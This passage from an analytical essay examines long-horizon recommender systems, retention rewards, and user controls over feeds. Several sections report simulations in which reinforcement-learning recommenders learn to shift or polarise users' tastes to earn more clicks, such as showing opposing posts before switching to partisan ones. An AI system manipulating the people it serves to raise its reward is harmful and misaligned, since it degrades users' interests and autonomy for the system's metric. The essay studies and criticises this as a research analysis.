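This system handled new shows poorly. It could learn nothing about how well a show kept its listeners until 60 days after the first listener discovered it, so until then it gave every new show the same default forecast. *Impatient Bandits* describes how Spotify fixed this by revising the forecast as each day's listening data comes in.

A simplified version uses only two quantities for each show: the average number of days on which listeners play it in the first 10 days, and the average over all 60. Across past shows, the 10-day figure has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, the 60-day figure has mean m and standard deviation s, and the correlation between them is ρ. A new show has had n listeners for 10 days, who played it on x days on average. The updated forecast is:

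forecast = m + ρ(s/s₁) × w × (x − m₁)

w = s₁²/(s₁² + v/n)

remaining uncertainty = s√(1 − ρ²w)

Here v is the variance between listeners to the same show, and w is the reliability of x, as in the shrinkage formula for estimates of self-control. Suppose m₁ = 1.6, s₁ = 0.3, m = 3, s = 1, ρ = 0.8 and v = 2.25, and listeners to the new show have played it on an average of 2.2 days.

| Listeners so far | Reliability w | Forecast of 60-day total | Remaining uncertainty |
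|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

Data from more listeners reduces the forecast's uncertainty. In this example, though, the uncertainty can't fall below 0.6 until data from later days arrives, because some shows start well and then lose their audience.

The full model does the same with all 60 days at once. It uses data from past shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day, and it adjusts for the overlap between one day's information and the next. In simulations with real listening records, the method made far fewer serious mistakes than waiting 60 days for full results, but it lost almost all of this advantage when it started without data from past shows. Judging shows by whether people came back on the second day also did poorly.

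The live test ran for two months in a system with hundreds of millions of users. The number of recommendations for new shows barely changed, but the system chose different shows and different people to recommend them to. On average, each appearance of a new show on someone's screen led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days than under the old system. Across all shows on the shelf, the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. The version that Spotify tested ranks shows by its best forecast and never recommends one just to learn about it, so a good show that attracts few early listeners could go unnoticed.

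### YouTube and the value of leaving

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a YouTube system that takes account of what users would do otherwise. Someone who ignores every suggestion on a page may still come back through the homepage or a search, so leaving the page isn't worth zero. The system ranks each video by:

score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

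The two probabilities apply when the user looks at that video. The lift is the expected future reward if they click, minus the expected future reward if they leave. The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch.

The first version of the system improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the chance of leaving improved it by a further 0.66%. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, the watch page's suggestions produced 0.2% more satisfaction, but the platform as a whole produced 0.46% less. That setting credited the page with viewing that would have happened anyway. The formula still covers only what people do on YouTube, so it gives no value to a user closing the app to go to sleep.

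### Why learning from logs is hard

All these systems learn at least partly from records of past behaviour, which creates three difficulties. One is working out what caused a delayed result. If someone still listens to a podcast after two months, the cause might be the recommendation that introduced it, later reminders, or an earlier playlist that kept the person on the app. The value of the first recommendation may also depend on whether the system will show the podcast again.

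The data also come from an older policy. Mazoure and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to logged choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. If the new policy picks an item half the time and the old one picked it a tenth of the time, that choice gets a weight of 5. The weights multiply over a sequence, so five such choices have a combined weight of 3,125, and a few sessions that happen to get large weights can determine the estimate. Mazoure and colleagues therefore keep the combined weight between 0.5 and 2, which makes the estimates steadier but less accurate for policies that differ a lot from the old one.

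Value estimates can also be unstable because the system has to estimate the value of actions that the log doesn't contain. A learner that seeks the highest value tends to pick the actions it has overestimated most. Xue and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating an above-average value from the logged actions alone. If half the actions logged in some state were worth 0 and half were worth 10, their setting would give 7 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This helps the policy improve on past decisions without relying on estimates for untried actions.

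Planning over a shorter period reduces all three difficulties, and the bonus that Mazoure and colleagues add at the end of each session stops the system from ignoring what comes later. They judge an action by:

advantage = rewards over the next k steps + γᵏV(state after k steps) − V(state now)

V is the expected future reward under the old policy, and k is about the length of a session. Suppose a shopper's current state is worth 12 and we ignore discounting within the session. A session with three purchases that leaves the shopper in a state worth 9 has an advantage of 0. One with two purchases that leaves them in a state worth 11 has an advantage of 1, so it is better despite having one fewer purchase.

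In one simulated task, policies that learned from these estimates earned 8,411 on average, with a spread of 32, compared with 1,499 and a spread of 8,005 for policies that learned from estimates over the full period. The method also did best in a simulation based on 10,000 users of a real service, where the goal was to get people to renew their subscriptions. Mazoure and colleagues did not test it on live users. The bonus describes how people behave after a session under the old policy, so it becomes less accurate as the new policy changes their behaviour.

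A platform can avoid much of the trouble with old data by collecting new data. Wu and colleagues let each version of their system rank videos for about 1% of traffic and train it on its own sessions from the past few days. They also occasionally move a random video to the top to see how people respond. This works for YouTube because 1% of its traffic is enormous. A small platform would need much longer to collect as much data.

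### What language models add

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a large language model reads a summary of the user's history and picks a few categories of content, avoiding any that the user has seen too much of. A reinforcement learner then picks items from those categories. This leaves it with far fewer items to choose from, which helps when most items have little data.

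The language model also learns from experience without retraining. After each session, it writes a short reflection on what worked. Later prompts include some of these reflections, preferably from the sessions that earned the most reward. In a simulator built on Kuaishou data, the system outperformed existing reinforcement learning methods.

A language model can supply general knowledge that a new platform's logs would not contain, such as that someone planning a wedding may soon want travel ideas. But it does not solve the problem of choosing a reward. Xia and colleagues define long-term satisfaction as the total clicks or ratings over a session. If people regretted the sessions with the most clicks, the system would still record what led to those clicks and repeat it with other users.

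### Do people come back because they are glad they did?

The main objection to using retention as the reward is that it measures the platform's success. People return to services they value and to services they use compulsively, and the system receives the same reward for both. Planning over months could make this worse, since it gives the recommender time to build a habit in users.

Pinterest's evidence doesn't resolve this objection. The Pinterest team argues that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, that people return sooner after longer sessions, and that returning sooner raises retention. Someone who saves a Pin from a closeup on the home feed goes on to view 7.8 more screens on average, compared with 4.5 for someone who has only opened the home feed. People also return sooner after longer sessions, by a median of 2.2 hours when the cutoff between long and short sessions is 5 minutes,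 and 2.7 hours when it is 20 minutes.

The team acknowledges that this link between session length and return is observational. Heavy users have long sessions and short gaps between them, so the pattern could appear even if lengthening a session had no effect on when anyone came back. Even if longer sessions do bring people back sooner, the reason could be that a satisfying session makes someone look forward to the next one, or that a compulsive session strengthens the habit of opening the app.

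Retention can also be a poor guide when nobody forms a habit. In the earlier example based on the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user would return whether the content made sessions worth 10, 5 or 1, and would leave only if it made them worth less than zero. In practice, users' alternatives vary from day to day, so better sessions should bring them back somewhat more often. Even so, a platform may be able to tell from retention that it is about to lose its users, but learn little about how much it benefits them. Retention can also miss harms that develop slowly, such as lost skills. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings of immediate satisfaction miss such harms in chatbots.

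The best reply is that retention improves on clicks and watch time, which most platforms would otherwise optimise. In Spotify's tests, the shows people were most likely to try were often not the ones they stayed with. Someone who plays the same podcast on ten separate days has chosen it ten times, whereas someone who watches ten clips on autoplay may have chosen only the first. The reply is stronger for podcasts than for feeds, because choosing a particular show a week later takes more thought than reopening an app while waiting for a lift. It justifies preferring retention to clicks, but not using retention alone.

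How the reward is defined can limit the damage. Maystre and colleagues count the days on which someone plays a show, so a six-hour binge counts no more than a single episode. A platform could similarly count the weeks in which a person visits at least once. A second visit at midnight would then add nothing to the reward, whereas it would if the reward were based on how soon people return. Visits that follow a notification could count for less, since the platform prompted them.

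To find out which explanation is right, a platform could randomly assign some users to the retention-trained policy, ask everyone whether their time was well spent, and offer everyone a way to limit their use. If the policy helps people, both retention and the survey answers should improve. If retention rises while more people set limits or say they want to cut down, the extra visits are probably compulsive. The survey should include people who have stopped visiting, or it will miss those who left to protect themselves.

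The platform could then use the answers in its objective by maximising retention only while reported value stays above a set level. Wu and colleagues train YouTube's system in a similar way, with one main objective and minimum levels for others, and the system adjusts the weights automatically during training. Before they introduced this method, a change to the model's design moved one of the secondary objectives by 13.15%, but afterwards the same change moved it by only 1.46%. A limit on regret would need similar protection, or the next engineering improvement might undo it without anyone noticing. It would also need separate levels for different groups of users, since Pinterest's one-second rule looked successful on average while it was driving less active users away.

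## Limit the incentive to change what users want

Even when the reward is well chosen, a designer has to consider how the system might raise it. A recommender that plans over months can raise its reward by finding items that suit the user's tastes. If exposure changes those tastes, it can also make the user easier to satisfy or more dependent on the service. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever some recommendations reliably lead to more engagement later.

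### When changing a taste pays

Suppose a news feed can show varied stories or angry political ones, and the system reward is 1 for each click. The user's taste is either broad or narrow.

| User's taste | Chance of clicking a varied story | Chance of clicking an angry story |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each angry story has a 10% chance of turning a user's broad taste narrow, and a narrow taste stays narrow. A one-step policy shows varied stories to a user with a broad taste, because they average 0.6 clicks each and angry stories average 0.4, so the taste never changes. A long-horizon policy can show angry stories from the start. It then gets 0.2 fewer clicks per story than the one-step policy until the taste narrows, which takes ten stories on average, and 0.3 more clicks per story after that.

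| Discount factor per story | Discounted clicks, varied stories | Discounted clicks, angry stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 85 |

If p is the chance that one angry story changes the user's taste, the system gains from trying to change it whenever γ is above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3p). This threshold is 0.87 when p is 10% and 0.985 when p is 1%, so when tastes change slowly, the system gains only if γ is very close to 1. The same calculation applies if the second row describes someone who has formed a habit of opening the app.

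The user ends up clicking on 90% of stories and choosing what they now like, so the click data would not show that the feed has become worse by their original taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) similarly finds in simulation that engagement can rise because people come to like what they see often, and asks whether engagement is a valid measure when tastes change.

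### Tastes on a circle

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Items are also directions. An item is worth more to a user the closer it is to their taste, and has negative value if it points the opposite way. Users start with tastes near 130°. Their choices are partly random, but more predictable when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, and a recommender gets more engagement from predictable users. Users gradually shift toward tastes that they expect the available content to satisfy.

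Carroll and colleagues trained a one-step policy and a long-horizon policy to maximise engagement, then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions to maximise the sum of the three scores, which in effect penalises moving users away from the last two sets of tastes.

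| Policy | Value by current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy gathered users into one small region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by the users' original tastes. The penalty prevented this but lowered engagement from 7.5 to 5.3. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30% and leaves engagement below that of the plain one-step policy. The penalised policy's high sum is less informative, because training maximised it.

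A real platform can't observe tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. The penalised long-horizon policies still scored higher than the unpenalised ones when this network estimated the scores. But it gave one unpenalised policy a score of 7.2 when the true sum was 3.4, so a platform relying on it would have badly underestimated the damage. The method also requires the designer to specify how tastes produce choices, the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to sonar.

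### Polarising first and satisfying later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as changing a user's opinions as part of a strategy to increase engagement. The paper's test compares the trained policy with the one that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on what users like. If the two policies would recommend different things in any situation, the trained policy exploits tampering.

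In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.1. Showing a partisan user a post from the other side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. If each such post multiplied that probability by 1.1, seven posts would raise it from 0.4 to the maximum for a strong left user.

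Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five kinds of user with a standard reinforcement learning method, rewarding it only for clicks. With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. During the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked but which strengthened their leaning.
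3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts.

The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it could show would change them. It did use it on partisan users whose click probabilities had not appeared in training.

A simple rule that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked one earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the recommender kept learning to tamper even though safer policies did about as well. The comparison is imperfect because the simple rule also polarised people by accident, since about a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user came from the other side.

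### Deliberate manipulation

In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied what would happen if an operator wanted to move users' opinions. Each simulated user has a political position between −1 and 1. Posts close to a user's position attract them, posts far from it repel them, and users who see too little that they like may leave. Sparr trained one recommender on all clicks, one only on clicks on extreme posts, and one only on clicks on moderate posts, then tested each on the same 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations.

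| Rewarded for clicks on | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Any post | 60% | 15% |
| Extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for extreme posts moved most users to one end of the scale or the other. It typically showed people agreeable posts until they were engaged, and then more extreme ones. About half of the centrists left. Sparr sees the lost clicks and users as a strong argument against deploying such a system. But the polarising version lost one percentage point of clicks and three percentage points of users, which a determined operator might accept.

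The recommender rewarded for all clicks shifted opinions little on average, unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's. The difference probably comes from the simulated users. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's position, so a moderate who sees moderate posts clicks as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarised users click more. A click reward therefore creates an incentive to change users only if the changed users click more, as in the second row of the news feed example.

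All these results come from simulations whose designers chose how tastes respond to exposure. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they picked a setting in which the incentive would be visible, and wrote that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice. There is experimental evidence that recommendations affect people's preferences, but evidence is lacking that a deployed recommender has learned to change tastes because doing so raises its later reward.

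### Over-familiar by accident

Samsun Knight's *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, describes a platform that reduces its users' enjoyment without benefiting itself. As Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, people in the model enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, then tire of it. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) supports this assumption, citing a review of 81 articles in which liking typically rose and then fell with exposure.

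High engagement can therefore mean that a style is good or only that the listener knows it well, and low engagement can mean that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet. Knight's platform may judge a new style over weeks when people take years to appreciate it. It may also mistake the effects of its own recommendations for fixed facts about quality. For example, a listener might rate a song 8 out of 10 when they haven't heard it recently and 3 when it's overplayed. A platform that plays the song every day will correctly predict a 3 each time, but it will never observe that the rating would return to 8 after a break.

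Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. In the model, moderate errors in the platform's predictions raise welfare because listeners hear overplayed favourites less and unfamiliar styles more, but large errors lower it. Knight's example is hip-hop, which might have failed an engagement test on disco listeners in 1978. The example is a thought experiment, and the results are theoretical and untested on real listeners. They still matter for choosing a remedy, because Knight recommends longer horizons and more experimentation, but a longer horizon also increases the incentive to tamper with users' preferences.

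### Keeping the horizon short

A one-step policy gains nothing by giving up clicks now to change users' tastes for later, but it can still change them as a side effect. If users with broad tastes clicked on angry stories 65% of the time, a one-step policy would show them those stories for the immediate clicks, and their tastes would still narrow. Carroll and colleagues' one-step policy also changed tastes, though less than their long-horizon policy did. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses an algorithm that assumes tastes are fixed and finds that it can polarise users if it relies heavily on what has worked so far.

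A team can also reintroduce the long horizon unintentionally. If it trains many one-step recommenders and keeps those with the best retention after three months, it is selecting for any changes in users that improved retention over that time.

Shortening the horizon also gives up the benefits of planning, such as helping a listener find a new podcast that holds their interest over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the part of the system that represents users has a short horizon, while parts that represent creators or society plan ahead. They have not tested it, and a part that plans for a creator's benefit would seem to have its own incentive to change users' tastes.

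A short-sighted system has a baseline too, which is the user's current taste, including any changes the system has already caused. Designers choose that baseline when they set the time horizon, even if they don't think of it as a choice.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

The news feed example shows how much a penalty depends on its baseline. The table gives the score per story when the system adds up the click probabilities under several tastes, weighting each taste equally.

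| Tastes used to score each story | Varied stories, taste still broad | Angry stories, taste now narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Current and initial | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Current, initial and "natural", if natural is broad | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Current, initial and "natural", if natural is narrow | 1.5 | 2.2 |

If the initial taste is added only once, the recommender still gains by changing the user when γ is above about 0.98. Adding a third taste removes this incentive if that taste is also broad. Carroll and colleagues define a user's "natural" taste as the one that would develop under random recommendations. In the example, half of all random stories would be angry, so the natural taste would turn narrow after 20 stories on average, and the penalty would then reward the change it was meant to prevent.

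Carroll and colleagues present random recommendations as a proxy for a person who could take in all the available content and choose freely, which they can't observe. The quality of the proxy depends on the catalogue. If most of a platform's videos are clickbait, random recommendations show how watching mostly clickbait affects people. A designer could instead use a chronological feed or a panel of non-users as the baseline, and each would permit different changes in what users want.

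A user's initial taste is an easier benchmark to define, but using it means counting every change as a loss. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, use a similar benchmark in a model of people who protect themselves by clicking less. After each click, the user's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest one and the recommended item. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, someone who starts at −1 and always clicks on items at +1 ends up at 0.25, slightly in favour of what they used to oppose. If they click less whenever they notice too much drift, they can stay near −1. In the model, this counts as protection even if the items contained good arguments.

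### Leaving a path out of the objective

A recommendation can raise later clicks in several ways, and a designer could choose not to reward some of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the unwanted path from the recommendation to the user's hidden tastes, then to later behaviour, and then to the reward. A designer could cut this path by rewarding the system for the clicks it would expect from a user whose tastes it had not influenced. In the news feed example, an angry story would then always earn 0.4 and a varied one 0.6, however narrow the user's tastes had become, so the system would gain nothing by narrowing them.

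This removes the motive for changing tastes but leaves the same side effects as a short horizon.

The designer also needs a model of what the user's tastes would be without the recommender's influence, and that model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently, but whose feed is still chosen as if they were uninterested. Updating the model from the person's clicks would fix this, but it would again reward the system for changing tastes, because the clicks also reflect what the system has shown them. For the same reason, several known remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function don't work for recommenders. They require that the hidden quantity, here the user's tastes, has no effect on what the system observes, but a recommender has to infer tastes from behaviour.

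### Asking people what they want to like

None of these methods distinguishes a change the user wants from one they would resent. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to Preference Manipulation in Recommender Systems Require Knowledge of Meta-Preferences* that a designer has to consider meta-preferences, or what people want to want. Someone may want to enjoy classical music more, or to care less about celebrity gossip. A penalty based on their initial tastes would discourage the system from helping them make a change they approve of.

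It is difficult to decide whether to count the answer a person gives before the change or the one they give after it. The user of the news feed might object beforehand to becoming absorbed in angry politics and be glad of it afterwards. Counting only the later answer would reward a system for changing what people approve of as well as what they like, while relying only on the earlier one would hold people to judgments they made before they knew what they were judging. A designer could require approval at both times, but a person has no earlier opinion about a genre they have never heard of. Collecting these answers also requires tools that people will use.

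### Why some change has to be allowed

The news feed table could also describe music, with pop in place of varied stories, jazz in place of angry stories, and songs played to the end in place of clicks. The listener starts out preferring pop, acquires a taste for jazz after about ten tracks, and then enjoys jazz more than they ever enjoyed pop. The calculation is the same, but the long-horizon policy now does what a good music teacher does. A rule strict enough to protect the news reader would keep the listener on pop forever, which is the failure that Knight describes.

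People also need experience to find out what they already like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her preferences from what she consumes, and a provider who can help or hinder this learning by choosing what to offer and in what combinations. If a platform always plays a new show right after an old favourite, for example, the viewer can't easily tell which of them made the evening enjoyable. A platform can therefore leave people mistaken about their own tastes without changing those tastes, so a penalty on change would not apply.

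Carroll and colleagues intend their baselines as lists of changes that are probably safe, and they recommend investigating departures from them, since some will be harmless. A platform could also use different baselines for different tastes. It might keep political outlook and late-night use close to what they would be without its recommendations, and let taste in music change freely. Someone would still have to decide how to group the tastes, and some changes would fall into both groups, such as a new interest in jazz that leads someone to listen late into the night.

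## Let users correct the objective, and meet legal limits

A recommender designed to protect people from their impulses can be wrong about a particular user. For example, it may steer someone away from comedy clips they have looked forward to all day. Users therefore need a way to correct the system. Some governments also now limit what a platform may show people without giving them a choice.

### Who decides that a pleasure is a mistake?

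The objection to designing for lasting value is that it is paternalistic. Someone, usually a designer, has to decide that a documentary is worth more than a clip, and that decision may only reflect their own taste. Users' regret is not a reliable test of value either, because people can feel guilty about an evening that did them good.

The usual reply is that the standard comes from the users themselves. *Recommended Selves* bases this reply on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of authenticity, in which people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. An addict who tries to quit and fails is acting on a desire he wishes he didn't have. On this view, a recommender that helps someone watch fewer clips imposes nothing on them if they wish they watched fewer.

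The reply applies only to people who have that wish. A platform can't identify them from viewing records, so it would have to ask users.

Asking users what they want can change their answer. *Recommended Selves* accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it, like a lawyer who realises she would rather paint after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. A prompt such as "Would you like less celebrity gossip?" could similarly create the preference it records.

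Too much control can also keep people from learning what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She probably would not have asked for these recommendations. *Recommended Selves* suggests controls that show people how the system has grouped them and let them choose whether to get more of the same. The explanation has to be specific, because "people like you" could mean people with the same habits or people in the same neighbourhood, and a user who guesses wrong may draw a false conclusion about who they are.

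The objection is a good argument against defaults that users can't override, but not against defaults altogether, since every ranking has one. A platform can reasonably start from what similar people say they value, but a person's considered instruction should take priority over that estimate, even when the instruction is to show more clips.

### How much foresight it takes to steer a feed

People already try to correct their feeds by skipping what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this is worthwhile. As in the session-length model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user has a reflective System 2, which here decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive System 1, which decides for how long. The algorithm records whether the user engaged, updates its estimate of what kind of user this is,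 and recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to this listener and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. Most other users want the singer, so the algorithm starts there.

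The listener can accept and get 8 every time. Or they can refuse, get nothing this time, and get 10 from then on, because the refusal shows that they are not like the singer's other fans. Let g be the listener's own discount factor per recommendation, as distinct from the recommender's γ. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − g) and refusing is worth 10g/(1 − g), so refusing pays if g is above 0.8. In general, if the tempting item is worth *a* and the better one is worth *b*, steering pays when:

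1/(1 − g) > b/(b − a)

Shirali calls the left side the user's effective horizon. Skipping the singer is worthwhile for this listener only if their horizon is longer than 5 recommendations. With a shorter one, their best strategy is to accept the singer every time, and they lose 2 units per recommendation for as long as they keep listening. People who discount steeply are the least likely to get a better feed by skipping, though they may have the most to gain from one.

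The condition applies to people with minority tastes. If enough users wanted calm music and were willing to refuse the singer, the algorithm would start with calm music and none of them would need foresight.

Shirali then adds a small costly signal, such as a button that takes an extra click and does nothing except show disinterest. The listener can now press the button and still play the singer some of the time, so correcting the feed costs them less. If c is the cost of pressing the button, and q is the time the better item holds the user divided by the time the tempting one does, the condition becomes:

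1/(1 − g) > (b − (qa − c))/(b − a)

The table uses b = 10, q = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 9.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |

The button helps only if the effort of using it is less than qa, which is 4 for this listener. Even if using it took no effort, they would need a horizon of more than 3. The button identifies the listener, but the algorithm still maximises listening time, and the singer's songs play for twice as long. The listener therefore has to reject the singer's songs about half the time before calm music yields more listening time. If a platform wants requests to work without this extra effort, it has to change what the algorithm maximises.

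The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that System 2 controls every decision to engage, which is doubtful when the next video plays automatically. It also treats the same person in different sessions as different types of user. The listener may want the singer in the evening, so a correction they make at work should not apply at home.

### Asking people while they scroll

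Controls on a settings page have a simpler problem, which is that people forget about them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that raises the question during viewing. Users name something they want to see more of or avoid, and a language model expands it into a list of relevant kinds of video. The extension prompts them in three situations:

- If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests a preference for avoiding them.
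- If it is unsure whether a video fits a preference, it asks.
- From time to time, it summarises what the person has been watching and how their preferences have changed the feed.

The Compass extension can't alter YouTube's ranking directly, so it generates viewing activity that influences the ranking. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If the feed is slow to change, it inserts matching videos directly. It also filters out videos the user wants to avoid, so they never appear.

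Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight people used Compass, and the other seven used a version without prompts. That version simulated engagement once for each new preference and again only when the user pressed a button.

| Average per participant | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
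| Share of the feed that people had asked to see more of | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 59% | 21% |
| Rounds of simulated engagement | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Compass users made 73 of their 92 preference refinements from within the feed. They also felt more in control of their feeds than the other group, in which one participant forgot that the system existed. The two groups found their versions equally easy to use.

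The larger share of matching videos is expected, since the extension searches for them and inserts them, so the watch times are more informative. If we take the averages at face value, Compass users spent about one and a half times as long on a matching video as on any other, while the comparison group spent about the same time on both. But watch time is the measure that the preferences were meant to correct. When Barua and colleagues asked people directly whether their time was well spent, Compass users gave higher ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Compass also made no significant difference to how much unwanted content people saw.

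Participants almost always asked for topics, such as football or New York restaurants, and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. The study therefore suggests that prompts help people who want a different feed, but it gives little evidence that they help people who want to stop scrolling. The study was very small, and the researchers recruited through personal connections, mainly targeting 18- to 24-year-olds. They call their results suggestive.

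Simulated engagement also adds views that no person made to YouTube's records, which will mislead anyone who uses those records to study tastes or self-control. A platform could avoid this by building the prompts itself and applying the answers directly.

### What platforms offered by late 2026

Several large platforms have moved from buttons on single posts to requests in ordinary language. Instagram was an early example. Its *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, which shows people an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Some posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which gives part of the explanation that *Recommended Selves* calls for. The label names the topic but doesn't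 explain why the system linked it to the user.

Facebook followed in October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can describe what they want in their own words, and that the app may ask a follow-up question when they mark a post as interesting or not. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" to make a request, such as more posts about podcasts (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). In the United States, YouTube is testing a custom feed that users create from a written prompt. TikTok lets people adjust how often they see each of more than ten topics (TikTok, 2025).

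| Control | What the user can request | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Anything they can describe | Meta combines the request with other signals |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic | Covers topics only |
| Threads, Dear Algo | More or less of something, in a public post | Lasts three days |
| YouTube, custom feed | A separate feed on a theme | Prompt expires after 30 days without use |
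| TikTok, Manage Topics | How often a topic appears | Never removes a topic completely |

Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, also lists a chronological feed, a 30-day pause on suggested posts, and a daily time limit. The time limit is only a reminder. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people could not override their limits immediately, so the results provide little evidence about how well a reminder works.

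People rarely used the older buttons. Meta noted in 2022 that someone might click "show more" or "show less" once a month but like or comment on posts every day. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Instagram was testing ways to reach its controls from inside the feed, including buttons under each video. The Compass results suggest this change is sensible, because people refined their preferences mainly when they did not have to leave the feed.

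### When people ask for one thing and watch another

A harder problem arises when a user asks for less celebrity gossip on Monday and watches three gossip videos on Thursday. If the system treats the request as just another signal, the views will gradually outweigh it. The request then stops working for the users who most need it, since people who never give in to gossip have little reason to ask.

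The platforms' descriptions suggest that users' behaviour still has a lot of influence. Videos watched in YouTube's custom feed enter the user's history and may affect their main recommendations. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, the head of Threads, Connor Hayes, says that engaging with many of the requested posts should make the main algorithm keep showing them. A three-day request can therefore have lasting effects that the user didn't ask for.

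*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps recommending stories about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that platforms should let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it. In Trattner's view, a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, even if they read a related article in the meantime. A request to "show less" could still adapt to behaviour, as long as the platform makes the difference clear.

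This seems right for anyone trying to change a habit. An expiry date is also useful, because old instructions can mislead just as old clicks can. Three days suits a request for posts about a basketball game, but someone trying to give up celebrity gossip needs much longer. The platform could ask how long the request should last and enforce the request as a fixed limit on the ranking, separate from the score that predicts engagement. It could ask again shortly before the request expires, in case the person's wishes have changed.

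### What the law requires

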